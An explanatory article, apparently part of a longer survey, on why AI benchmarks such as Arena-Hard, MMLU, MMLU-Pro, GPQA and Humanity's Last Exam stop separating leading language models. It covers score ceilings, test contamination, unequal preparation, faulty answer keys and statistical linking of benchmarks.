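| Judge | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4.1 by default, Gemini 2.5 for the official leaderboard |
| Leading score in the project's results | 92.0% (o1-mini, November 2024) | 86.8% (o3, 2025) |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 95.6% (developer's figure) | 49.0% |

Qwen3-235B-A22B went from near the top of the scale to the middle. The prompts and the judge also changed, but the much stronger baseline is clearly the main reason. The creative writing prompts use a different baseline, Gemini 2.0 Flash. o3 scored 92.4% against it, so that part of version 2.0 had little room for higher scores from the start.

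Arena-Hard again separates the models of early 2025, and not only the top five. On the hard prompts, about 90% of the pairs among all 28 ordinary models are separate. This figure is only loosely comparable with the 87.4% of 2024, because Yorke's reproduction of the version 2.0 procedure gives 90% intervals, which are narrower than 95% ones.

Seven models scored between 47.9% and 51.3%, and the test can't separate any of the 21 pairs among them. Their scores are close to the baseline's, where a difference in strength has the largest effect on the win rate, so the ceiling can't be the reason. The models may be about equally good on these prompts, or the test may have too few prompts to show the difference.

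The ranking also depends heavily on style control. Applying it to the same answers and verdicts lowers Gemini 2.5's score on hard prompts from 70.1% to 55.9% and moves it from second to seventh among the 28 models. This 14-point drop is several times the width of the confidence intervals, which do not account for uncertainty about whether to apply style control.

It is harder to tell whether version 2.0 still separates the strongest models. The highest score on LLM Stats' *Arena-Hard v2* list is 86.2%, for Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, but LLM Stats doesn't specify which prompts or judge each developer used. Eleven of the 16 entries are versions of Alibaba's Qwen, so the list is little help in comparing the leading models of different companies. On the hard prompts, even a model much stronger than o3 could score at most 13 points higher.

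The newer baseline has also made the test less useful for weak models. *RSI Arena* (2026) used Arena-Hard 2.0 to test ten models that AI agents had trained, and eight of them scored between 3.3% and 5.9%. A baseline strong enough to separate the best models will be too strong for models like these, so no single baseline can work for the whole range of models.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a baseline close to the models under comparison and replacing it as those models improve. A small trial is enough to find a suitable baseline. With eight or more models and only ten prompts, their estimates of each baseline's informativeness correlated above 0.91 with the results from all 750 prompts.

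## Experiments on exposure: how much of a high score comes from training on the test

When a new model scores five points higher on MMLU than its predecessor, the gain could have three causes. The training data may have contained MMLU's own questions, so the model memorized some of the answers. It may have contained many similar questions, which taught the model to do well on this kind of exam. Or the model's knowledge and reasoning may have improved in general.

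Exposure includes memorising test questions and practising on similar ones. Either can make a score misleading, because benchmarks are supposed to measure general improvement and the gain may not carry over to other tasks. Practice is hard to separate from general improvement, since a model that practises on enough medical questions also learns some medicine. Researchers therefore check whether a gain on one test also appears on related tests.

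### Adding test questions to the training data

The most direct experiment is to train a model on a test and see how much its score rises. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) did this with Qwen2.5-7B and six reasoning benchmarks. After further training on 15,000 unrelated examples, the model averaged 42.5%. With 10,000 unrelated examples and three copies of every test question, it averaged 53.3%. A version trained on 1.2 million unrelated examples averaged 61.2%, so a large amount of ordinary training can raise a score more than training on the test.

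Developers try to remove test questions from their training data, but their filters mostly look for matching text. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) looked in Olmo 3's published training data for *semantic duplicates*, which are worded differently from a test question but teach a model to solve the same problem. Every problem in MBPP, a set of basic programming tasks, had at least one semantic duplicate there, as did 76% of the problems in a harder programming test. No single filter tested in the paper removed more than 6.5% of these duplicates.

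Spiesberger and colleagues then trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the questions in MuSR, a test of multi-step reasoning. Its accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the unseen half. They estimated that duplicates naturally make up 4 in 10,000 training examples. At that rate, accuracy on the unseen half still rose by 10 to 11 points. Accuracy on a related test stayed flat, but Olmo 3 scored close to chance on that test, so a real improvement might not have shown. The experiment did not include MMLU, and the effect varied between benchmarks.

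Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and found matching text along with the correct answer for 13.8% of them. This doesn't show that any model has memorized those questions. They also report that rewording 100 MMLU questions lowered scores, but DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, got only 29% of the original questions right, which suggests a fault in the scoring.

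### MMLU-CF: new questions and a hidden test set

Replacing the questions is another way to look for exposure. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *MMLU-CF*, built a new test in the style of MMLU:

1. They extracted 2.7 million multiple-choice questions from public websites and cleaned them, which left 1.66 million.
2. GPT-4o rated each question's difficulty from 0 to 9, and the researchers selected 50,000 centred on level 6. By the same ratings, nearly a third of MMLU's questions were below level 4.
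3. Three language models checked the questions for errors and harmful content.
4. The researchers reworded the questions, shuffled the options and, about half the time, replaced one option with "None of the other choices".
5. They published 10,000 questions and kept another 10,000 secret.

GPT-4o scored 88.0% on MMLU and 73.4% on the secret questions. Zhao and colleagues also tested three models before and after each change to the wording and options, which shows where most of the drop came from.

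| | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 88.0% | 71.4% | 68.1% |
| New questions, original form | 79.8% | 65.3% | 63.8% |
| Reworded | 78.6% | 63.1% | 62.3% |
| Reworded, options shuffled | 77.9% | 62.8% | 61.8% |
| All changes, including "None of the other choices" | 73.4% | 58.2% | 57.1% |

More than half of GPT-4o's 14.6-point fall came from switching to the new questions, which were harder by design. Another 4.5 points came from the "None of the other choices" option, which can also make a question harder. Rewording and shuffling should leave the difficulty about the same, and together they lowered GPT-4o's score by only 1.9 points. The other two models lost about as much, so the gaps between the models hardly changed.

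The 1.9 points do not isolate the effect of exposure to MMLU, because the new questions also came from public websites. When Zhao and colleagues made the same changes to MMLU itself, GPT-4o's score fell further, which they interpret as a sign that the model had seen MMLU. They also found that some models, given only an MMLU question, reproduced its answer options exactly.

The order of the models changed somewhat. GPT-4o stayed first, Qwen2.5-72B moved from fifth to second, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from third to sixth. Exposure is only one possible reason, because the MMLU scores did not all come from the same procedure and the new test has a different mix of subjects, with 13% of its questions on computer science.

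Among the five models with the highest MMLU scores, the gap between best and worst was 2.7 points on MMLU and 4.7 points on MMLU-CF. But MMLU-CF has fewer questions, and scores near 70% have larger standard errors than scores near 90%. Measured in standard errors of the difference, the gap grew only from about 6.7 to 7.3, so the new questions did little to make these models easier to separate.

The secret half was meant to reveal future leaks. At release, most models' scores on the public and secret halves were within a point of each other. A growing gap would suggest that models had trained on the public half. Spiesberger and colleagues' results suggest that this check could miss a leak, because training on one half of a test can raise scores on both.

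### Replacing the right answer with "none of the others"

A model that remembers only the right answer to a question can't use that memory if the answer is missing. In *None of the Others*, Sánchez Salido, Gonzalo and Marco (2025) therefore replaced the correct option in 13,346 MMLU questions with "None of the other answers", which then became correct. They made the same change to 950 questions from a Spanish university entrance exam that had never been public. The table shows results for six of the 16 models on the English versions of both tests.

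| | MMLU, original | MMLU, changed | Private exam, original | Private exam, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 89% | 65% | 92% | 77% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 40% | 87% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 58% | 85% | 69% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 81% | 51% | 84% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B | 72% | 60% | 60% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 66% | 9% | 72% | 14% |

On average, the models lost 57% of their original accuracy on MMLU. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from second to fifth in the ranking, while DeepSeek-R1 70B rose from eighth to second. Among the four models that scored highest on the original questions, the gap between the best and worst grew from 8 points to 25.

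Sánchez Salido and colleagues attribute much of the fall in accuracy to memorisation. But accuracy also fell by 50% on the private exam, whose questions the models are very unlikely to have seen. Exposure could explain why the fall was about seven percentage points larger on the other exam, although the two exams also differ in content. If the models had memorised the original wording, translating the questions should have reduced the fall, but on both exams the average fall was slightly larger in translation.

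GPT-3.5 Turbo's score of 9% suggests an explanation other than training on the test. Blind guessing would give about 25%, so the model must have been avoiding the new option, "none of the others". That option is rarely correct in ordinary exams, so a model may learn to avoid it without having seen any MMLU question.

The changed questions are also harder, because a model has to reject three wrong answers instead of recognising a good one. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *None of the Above, Less of the Right*, tested 28 models on MMLU and found that scores fell 48.1% in business ethics but only 14.6% in mathematics. In mathematics, a model can calculate the answer and see that it isn't listed, while in business ethics it has to decide that every listed answer is wrong, not just imperfect. The wide gaps this change produces may therefore reflect differences in how well models rule out options,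 or how willing they are to pick an unusual one.

### Training on Chatbot Arena data

Arena-Hard's prompts come from Chatbot Arena, and companies with models on that site receive some of its users' prompts. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) tested how much training on such data helps in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They gave three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model the same amount of further training, with 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples taken from the Arena. The rest covered instruction following, mathematics, programming and other languages. GPT-4o then compared each model's answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama 3.1 8B.

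| Share of Arena data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 26.4 points, a relative gain of 112%. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains from Arena data are specific to the Arena, because MMLU scores did not rise. But MMLU is a weak check of this, because Arena data could have made the model better at answering users' requests in general without much effect on its score in a multiple-choice exam. Open-ended requests from another source would be a better test.

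Some of the gain may also come from repeated prompts. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the Arena's prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025. A training set drawn from the Arena could therefore contain some Arena-Hard prompts or close variants of them.

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects that the experiment used a fixed set of 500 prompts and a model judge instead of human votes, so it did not show a 112% gain on Chatbot Arena itself. The objection is fair, but the response does not dispute the gain on Arena-Hard.

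Several of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the Arena, so both sides had an interest in the outcome. The experiment also used a small model with plenty of room to improve. On the Bradley-Terry scale, the same gain in strength would raise a 90% win rate to about 97%, a much less visible change.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't subtract the effect of test-related training from a model's score. A group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems instead tried to equalise that effect by giving every model the same test-related training before evaluating it.

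Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, applied this to MMLU. They call practice on similar questions *training on the test task* and consider it legitimate, unlike training on the test's own questions. They compared 56 models from before and after November 2023, when developers increasingly began to mention such practice in their reports. To allow for differences in computing power, they fitted this formula:

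A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing power used to train it, and r is the accuracy of blind guessing. Accuracy starts to rise once log C passes c, at a rate set by α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at equal computing power.

On MMLU, that lead was 7.3 points. The researchers then trained all 56 models on about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and the lead shrank to 0.5 points, which was not statistically significant. The extra training was tiny compared with the original training, so it probably taught the older models how to answer such questions more than it taught them new facts.

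Memorised questions are unlikely to explain newer models' original lead on MMLU, since these models were evidently better at its multiple-choice format. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, they had no significant lead when the researchers scored each option by how likely a model was to write it. When the same questions listed the options by letter, as MMLU does, newer models led by roughly as much as they did on MMLU.

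Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, not including MMLU or Arena-Hard. Before each test, every model trained on up to 50,000 examples from that benchmark's own training set. The researchers then measured how well each pair of benchmarks agreed on the order of the models, using Kendall's τ:

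τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in opposite orders) / all pairs

The average rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, two benchmarks on average put 88% of model pairs in the same order after equal preparation, compared with 76% before. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar effect with a form of reinforcement learning that rewards a model for its answers and needs no separate training set.

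Unequal preparation therefore seems to cause much of the disagreement between benchmarks. But the 61 models ranged from 70 million to 14 billion parameters, and models that differ so much in size are easier to rank consistently than five top models. The method also measures how good a model could become with further training, while most users want to know how good it is now. It is hard to apply to the leading commercial models, because some companies don't easily allow outsiders to train them further.

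### How much of the bunching exposure can explain

When two models have memorised the same share of a test's questions, the gap between their scores shrinks by only that share. A model that has memorised a random share m of the questions and would get a share p of the rest right scores m + (1 − m)p. The table shows the effect for two models that would score 85% and 80% without exposure.

| Questions memorised | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
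|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 80% | 5 points |
| 20% by both | 88% | 84% | 4 points |
| 20% by model A only | 88% | 80% | 8 points |
| 20% by model B only | 85% | 84% | 1 point |

If both models had memorised the 13.8% of MMLU questions that Reddy M and Karmakar found online, the lead would shrink only to 4.3 points. They would have to memorise half the test to halve the lead. The effect is probably smaller still. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are the most likely to appear in training data, and strong models would get most of those right anyway.

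Unequal exposure can have a larger effect. It can hide a real lead, create a false one or reverse the order. The order would reverse here if only model B had memorised 30% of the questions. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiment, where the seven-point lead disappeared, unequal practice had been widening the gap between MMLU scores. In *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) argues that practice makes a comparison unfair only when some developers do much more of it than others, and proposes releasing all Arena data to everyone.

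Exposure probably explains a few points of a high MMLU score and some changes in ranking, but not most of the closeness between top scores. Rewording the questions lowered the scores of the three models in the MMLU-CF experiment by similar amounts, and new questions separated the leading models of 2024 only slightly better. The effect of practice on similar questions is less certain. All the leading developers may have trained their models on enough similar questions to push their scores towards the ceiling together, and nobody has run the equal-preparation experiment on their best models.

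On Arena-Hard, unequal exposure is the greater concern. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. If companies train on the data they receive, a model could have a clear lead on Arena-Hard just because it was trained on more Arena prompts.

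## Harder replacements: what happened when the questions were made more difficult

Harder questions should widen the gaps between strong models' scores if MMLU is too easy for them, but not if the models are equally good. Scores on three harder exams, MMLU-Pro, GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, allow only a rough test of this, because each exam also differs from MMLU in subject matter, format or how its makers picked questions.

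### MMLU-Pro

By mid-2024, as Wang and colleagues observed, leading models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored 86% or 87% on MMLU, about the same as GPT-4 a year earlier. GPT-4o had improved by more than 10% on MATH, the set of competition problems, but gained only about one point on MMLU. Wang and colleagues built MMLU-Pro in four steps:

1. They ran eight small models on MMLU and removed the 5,886 questions that more than four of them answered correctly.
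2. They added new problems, mostly technical and many at college level, from a website of worked solutions and two existing collections, TheoremQA and SciBench.
3. GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options, to bring most questions from four options to ten.
4. Experts checked the answers, and Gemini 1.5 Pro pointed out "wrong" options that might be correct.

MMLU-Pro has 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. When both models wrote out their reasoning, GPT-4o led GPT-4 Turbo by 8.9 points on MMLU-Pro, compared with 2.2 on MMLU.

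Wang and colleagues made all these changes at once, but the effects of some can be roughly estimated. If both models had answered all the removed questions correctly, dropping those questions would widen the MMLU lead from 2.2 to 3.8 points, because the same difference in correct answers is divided by fewer questions. With blind guessing, the gap in scores is 75% of the gap in knowledge when there are four options and 90% when there are ten, so the extra options would widen the lead to about 4.5 points. Correcting the answer key adds little, since a wrong key usually lowers both models' scores equally. The new problems and more tempting wrong options would then account for about half of the nine-point lead.

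The results by subject suggest that the new problems matter most:

| Subject in MMLU-Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4o's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 55.0% | 35.9% | 19.1 |
| Physics | 74.7% | 61.0% | 13.7 |
| Mathematics | 76.1% | 62.8% | 13.3 |
| History | 70.1% | 67.7% | 2.4 |
| Psychology | 79.2% | 78.3% | 0.9 |
| Law | 51.0% | 51.2% | −0.2 |

All the history and law questions in MMLU-Pro come from MMLU, as do about 60% of the psychology questions. The MMLU questions in every subject went through the same filter and expert review and received extra answer options, yet GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo scored almost the same in these three subjects, even though law was hard for both. MMLU-Pro separates the two models mainly because it has many more problems of the kind GPT-4o had become better at, so MMLU's content was as much a weakness as its easiness for comparing them.

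Making the questions harder also created new faults. Among the questions taken from MMLU, the experts found 350 wrong answers, 385 unusable questions and 1,953 correct options marked as wrong. GPT-4 Turbo probably added most of those options. The experts removed the faults they found, but some errors from MMLU remained.

MMLU-Pro at first left models plenty of room to improve. Wang and colleagues examined 120 of GPT-4o's mistakes and attributed 39% to faulty reasoning, 35% to missing knowledge and 12% to calculation errors. Most of that room is now gone. The best score that Agarwal and Jain found in August 2026 was 91.6%, for Claude Opus 5. Artificial Analysis, a company that runs its own tests of AI models, now lists MMLU-Pro among its "legacy" evaluations in *Intelligence Benchmarking*.

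### GPQA

Specialists in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the questions for GPQA, released in November 2023. To test their difficulty, a second group of specialists in the same field tried to answer them, as did skilled people from other fields, who could search the web for as long as they liked. The Diamond subset keeps the 198 questions that the second group of specialists got right and most of the outsiders got wrong. CodeSOTA's *Reasoning benchmarks*, a page that collects published results, gives human baselines of about 65% for specialists and 34% for outsiders. GPT-4 scored about 39% when GPQA came out.

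This procedure protects against wrong answer keys, because a specialist who works out the right answer will disagree with a wrong key. The test is so small because the procedure is slow and expensive.

By April 2026, the five highest GPQA Diamond scores on CodeSOTA's list ran from 90.1% to 91.9%. That range is 1.8 points, or less than four questions, while even a paired comparison typically needs a gap of about 4.2 points to separate two models. The top scores had therefore bunched together within 29 months of the test's release. In August 2026, the best score in Agarwal and Jain's survey was 94.1%, for GPT-5.6 Sol, or about 12 wrong answers. The questions are now too easy for top models, and there are too few of them to measure the differences that remain.

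### Humanity's Last Exam

Dan Hendrycks, who led the work on MMLU, conceived a much harder exam, which his organisation, the Center for AI Safety, built with the data company Scale AI. The paper *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presents it as the last closed-ended academic test of its breadth. According to Scale AI, nearly 1,000 experts from 50 countries contributed questions and competed for $500,000 in prizes, including $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions. About a quarter of the questions are multiple choice, and the rest require a short exact answer.

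Leading models tried every question submitted to Humanity's Last Exam. A question went on to two rounds of human review only if the models failed it or, on multiple choice, did worse than guessing. The first public version, released in January 2025, had 3,000 questions. The makers then offered rewards for finding errors, and the current version has 2,500 questions.

The best models scored below 10% at release, but low scores were almost inevitable because the models used to screen the questions had already failed them once. Models that took no part in the screening, including later ones, don't have this handicap, so the screening models' first scores are of little use for comparing the two groups.

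By 1 May 2026, Scale AI's results, reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, showed a wide spread:

| | Score | Lead over the next model, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 2.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 3.8 |
| Muse Spark | 40.6% | 4.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 11.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24.4% | |

With 2,500 questions and scores near 45%, two models must be about 2.8 points apart to be distinguishable if their answers are not compared question by question. The exam therefore separated every pair of adjacent models in this table except the first. Claude Opus 5 had the best score in Agarwal and Jain's August survey, 64.7%, but it could use tools, so its score is not comparable with those in the table.

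In September 2026, the makers released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions from the exam. Claude Fable 5.2 has since scored 80.2% on it, GPT-6.2 Astra 72.2% and Gemini 4 Neon 71.3%. The eight-point lead is about twice the gap that chance could easily produce, but the 0.9-point gap between the second and third models is too small to rank them. Almost two years after the exam's release, its questions still separate some of the strongest models, though as scores rise above 80%, there will soon be too little room for a lead this large.

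| | Released | Best score at first | Best later score | Top scores bunched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | November 2023 | About 39% | 94.1% (Diamond, August 2026) | By April 2026 |
| MMLU-Pro | June 2024 | 72.6% | 91.6% (August 2026) | Likely, but a full top five is lacking |
| Humanity's Last Exam | January 2025 | Below 10% | 64.7% with tools (August 2026) | Not by May 2026 |

### Why the hardest questions are often faulty

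In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 30% of the answers to the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The exam's makers partly replicated the finding and started HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated version. Chemistry, biology and medicine make up about 18% of the exam, so up to about 5% of all its questions are in doubt from this finding alone. Other users also reported problems, which led Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) to check and revise the exam systematically in *HLE-Verified*.

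Keeping only the questions that models fail makes wrong answer keys much more common. Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong key. If the screening models solve 90% of the sound questions and never agree with a wrong key, 95 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones remain, so the faulty share rises from 5% to 34%. If human reviewers then remove half of the faulty questions, about 21% of the remaining questions are still faulty.

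The share of faulty questions among those that pass the screen rises as models improve. If the models in this example had solved only half of the sound questions, 475 of those would have passed and the faulty share would have been under 10%. A test maker who wants questions beyond today's best models has to choose from the few they fail, where faulty questions are concentrated. GPQA Diamond's rule helps exclude faulty questions because it requires specialists to answer correctly. The rule is harder to apply to Humanity's Last Exam, where a question may be so specialised that few people other than its author can check the answer.

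These faults lower the highest score a model can reach more than they obscure the ranking, unless some models have learned to reproduce the wrong answers. But they make it hard to know how much scores can still improve. Top scores on HLE-Diamond are far above earlier scores on the full exam, and both better questions and newer models could have contributed.

### Whether the order changed

The harder exams have mostly separated models that had similar scores, and have seldom clearly reversed the order of models. GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Phi-3-medium, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B rank in the same order on MMLU and MMLU-Pro when they reason before answering. GPT-4 Turbo scored about the same as Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Opus on MMLU, but about five points lower than both on MMLU-Pro. Gemini 1.5 Pro (69.0%) and Claude 3 Opus (68.5%) were still too close to separate on the harder exam.

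GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam can be compared in a similar way, although the model versions differ slightly. On CodeSOTA's GPQA Diamond list, Gemini 3 Pro was first, Claude Opus 4.6 second and Kimi K2.6 third, all within 1.4 points. On Humanity's Last Exam, models from the same three families came in the same order but were spread over 22 points, so the near-tie on GPQA Diamond evidently hid real differences.

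Agarwal and Jain's survey shows how one model's distance from the leaders grows with difficulty. Sarvam-105B had the highest MMLU score they found, but on the harder tests it fell further and further behind:

| | Best score in the survey | Sarvam-105B | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 91.6% | 81.7% | 9.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 94.1% | 78.7% | 15.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 64.7% | 11.2% | 53.5 |

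The logistic curve of item response theory gives a difference in ability of 0.9 units for MMLU-Pro, 1.5 for GPQA Diamond and 2.7 for Humanity's Last Exam. These figures would be about the same if the easier tests had only compressed the same difference in ability. The harder tests probably draw on something else in which the models differ more, such as skill with tools. The leading model also isn't the same in every row, and developers ran most of these tests themselves.

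The ranking of models on a harder test can still depend on its mix of subjects. Claude 3 Opus came third overall on MMLU-Pro but had the highest law score of any leading model, at 53.5%. It could have come first on a version with more law questions and fewer engineering questions.

### What a ranking can be trusted for

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who also worked on the equal-preparation experiments, argues that rankings are the most reliable thing benchmarks produce. He makes the case in a book, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025), and in an article of the same title for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. His main evidence is ImageNet, the collection of labelled photographs that drove progress in image recognition in the 2010s. Models that did better on ImageNet also did better on many other image collections. Researchers also built ImageNot,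 a dataset designed to match ImageNet only in size, and retrained the important models of the period on it. The models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet, although accuracy does not carry over between datasets in this way.

On this view, a drop from 87% on MMLU to 73% on MMLU-Pro means little by itself, while the order of the models should hold up. But Hardt does not think language-model rankings have proved as reliable. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers AI benchmarks fundamentally broken, though fixable.

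One of his reasons is unequal preparation, which wasn't a problem on ImageNet because all the models used the same training set. Another is that a ranking over many tasks can change for irrelevant reasons. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks out of three, and a leaderboard ranks them by average position. A's positions are 1, 1 and 2, and B's are 2, 2 and 1, so A leads. If two weak models join and both beat A, but not B, on the third task, A's positions become 1, 1 and 4 while B's stay the same. B then takes the lead, although neither A nor B has changed. MMLU avoids this ranking problem because it adds up correct answers instead of positions.

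Hardt also doubts that model judges can replace human graders for the newest models. Statistical methods can use a small number of human verdicts to correct a judge's bias. But when the tested model is at least as good as the judge, even the best such method helps no more than doubling the number of human verdicts would.

Even a perfectly stable ranking may measure the wrong thing. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2022) object to treating any fixed test as a measure of general ability. They compare such tests to a museum in a children's book that claims to display everything in the world. A test contains a limited set of questions that particular people chose for particular reasons, so it can be useful for something narrower but can't represent "language understanding" as a whole. Adding harder questions doesn't remove this objection.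 *Measuring what Matters* (2025) recommends that test makers define the ability they want to measure and justify why their questions measure it.

A test of obscure facts can rank models consistently, but it measures a narrow ability. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) uses 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, on facts such as the founding year of a little-known institution or the research field of a rarely cited scientist. Reasoning doesn't help a model that hasn't stored the fact. Among 93 open models, the logarithm of model size accounted for 91% of the variation in scores. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, whereas on MMLU, by 2026, a model with 7 billion parameters could match a 2023 model with 70 billion.

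Models that score alike on reasoning tests can still differ in how much they know. But Li's ranking would often be a poor guide for choosing a model for mathematics. The ranking is consistent partly because Li dropped any question that a stronger reference model missed and a weaker one answered correctly, which removes evidence against the expected order.

### Alternatives to harder questions

A stricter scoring rule can spread models out on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple tasks, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam above them in a picture. The tasks were grouped into 136 families of four related prompts. The top five models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related prompts, their scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%.

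Part of this widening comes simply from requiring four correct answers instead of one. A model that succeeds 98% of the time gets all four independent attempts right 92% of the time, and one that succeeds 96% of the time does so 85% of the time. The stricter score is also based on only 136 families, so two models may need to be up to about eight points apart to be distinguishable. The test can therefore distinguish the best of the five models from the worst, but not most models ranked next to each other. Failures of visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, so the test mainly measures how reliably models read images. That reliability still matters to users, and a single attempt at a harder question would not measure it.

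Regularly replacing a benchmark's questions doesn't guarantee that it will separate strong models. New questions limit memorisation, but they don't keep the test hard or stop developers from training models on similar ones. LiveBench is updated regularly, yet its top scores in 2025 were within 1.1 points of each other.

Artificial Analysis replaces whole tests instead of single questions. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of several benchmarks. In September 2026, version 4.3.2 had ten components, including the original Humanity's Last Exam. Version 5.0 has nine. It replaces the original exam with HLE-Diamond and a physics test with a harder version, drops three components, and adds two for programming and science.

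Strong models still nearly tied after the index's components were made harder. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported scores of 53 for Gemini 4 Argon, 53 for GPT-6 Astra and 52 for GPT-6.1 Sol on the September version of the index. These scores are far from 100, so a ceiling on the index as a whole can't explain the near-tie. The models may be about equally good overall, or averaging over many kinds of work may cancel out large differences between them. Changing the components also means that scores from different versions can't be compared directly.

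Statistical linking deals with that problem by placing many benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index applies the two-parameter curve of item response theory to whole benchmarks, giving each one a difficulty and a discrimination as if it were a single question. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks to one another. Suppose a model scores 90% on an old test and 20% on a new one, and both tests have a discrimination of 1. Its capability is then 2.2 units above the old test's difficulty and 1.4 units below the new test's, so the new test is 3.6 units harder. A later model that scores 50% on the new test has a capability equal to that test's difficulty, and would be expected to score about 97% on the old test, even if nobody has run it on that test.

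This makes it possible to compare GPT-4 with models released years later, even when no single benchmark is useful for testing both. But linking can't separate two top models that score the same on every benchmark. The curve also assumes that a model can score 100% on every benchmark and that one kind of ability drives all the scores, so wrong answer keys and specialised models both distort it. If a developer publishes only its model's best results, the estimate for that model will be too high.

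In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models, including the two that lead the index, tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. The index could rank all six correctly without showing whether any of them is good enough for a particular job.
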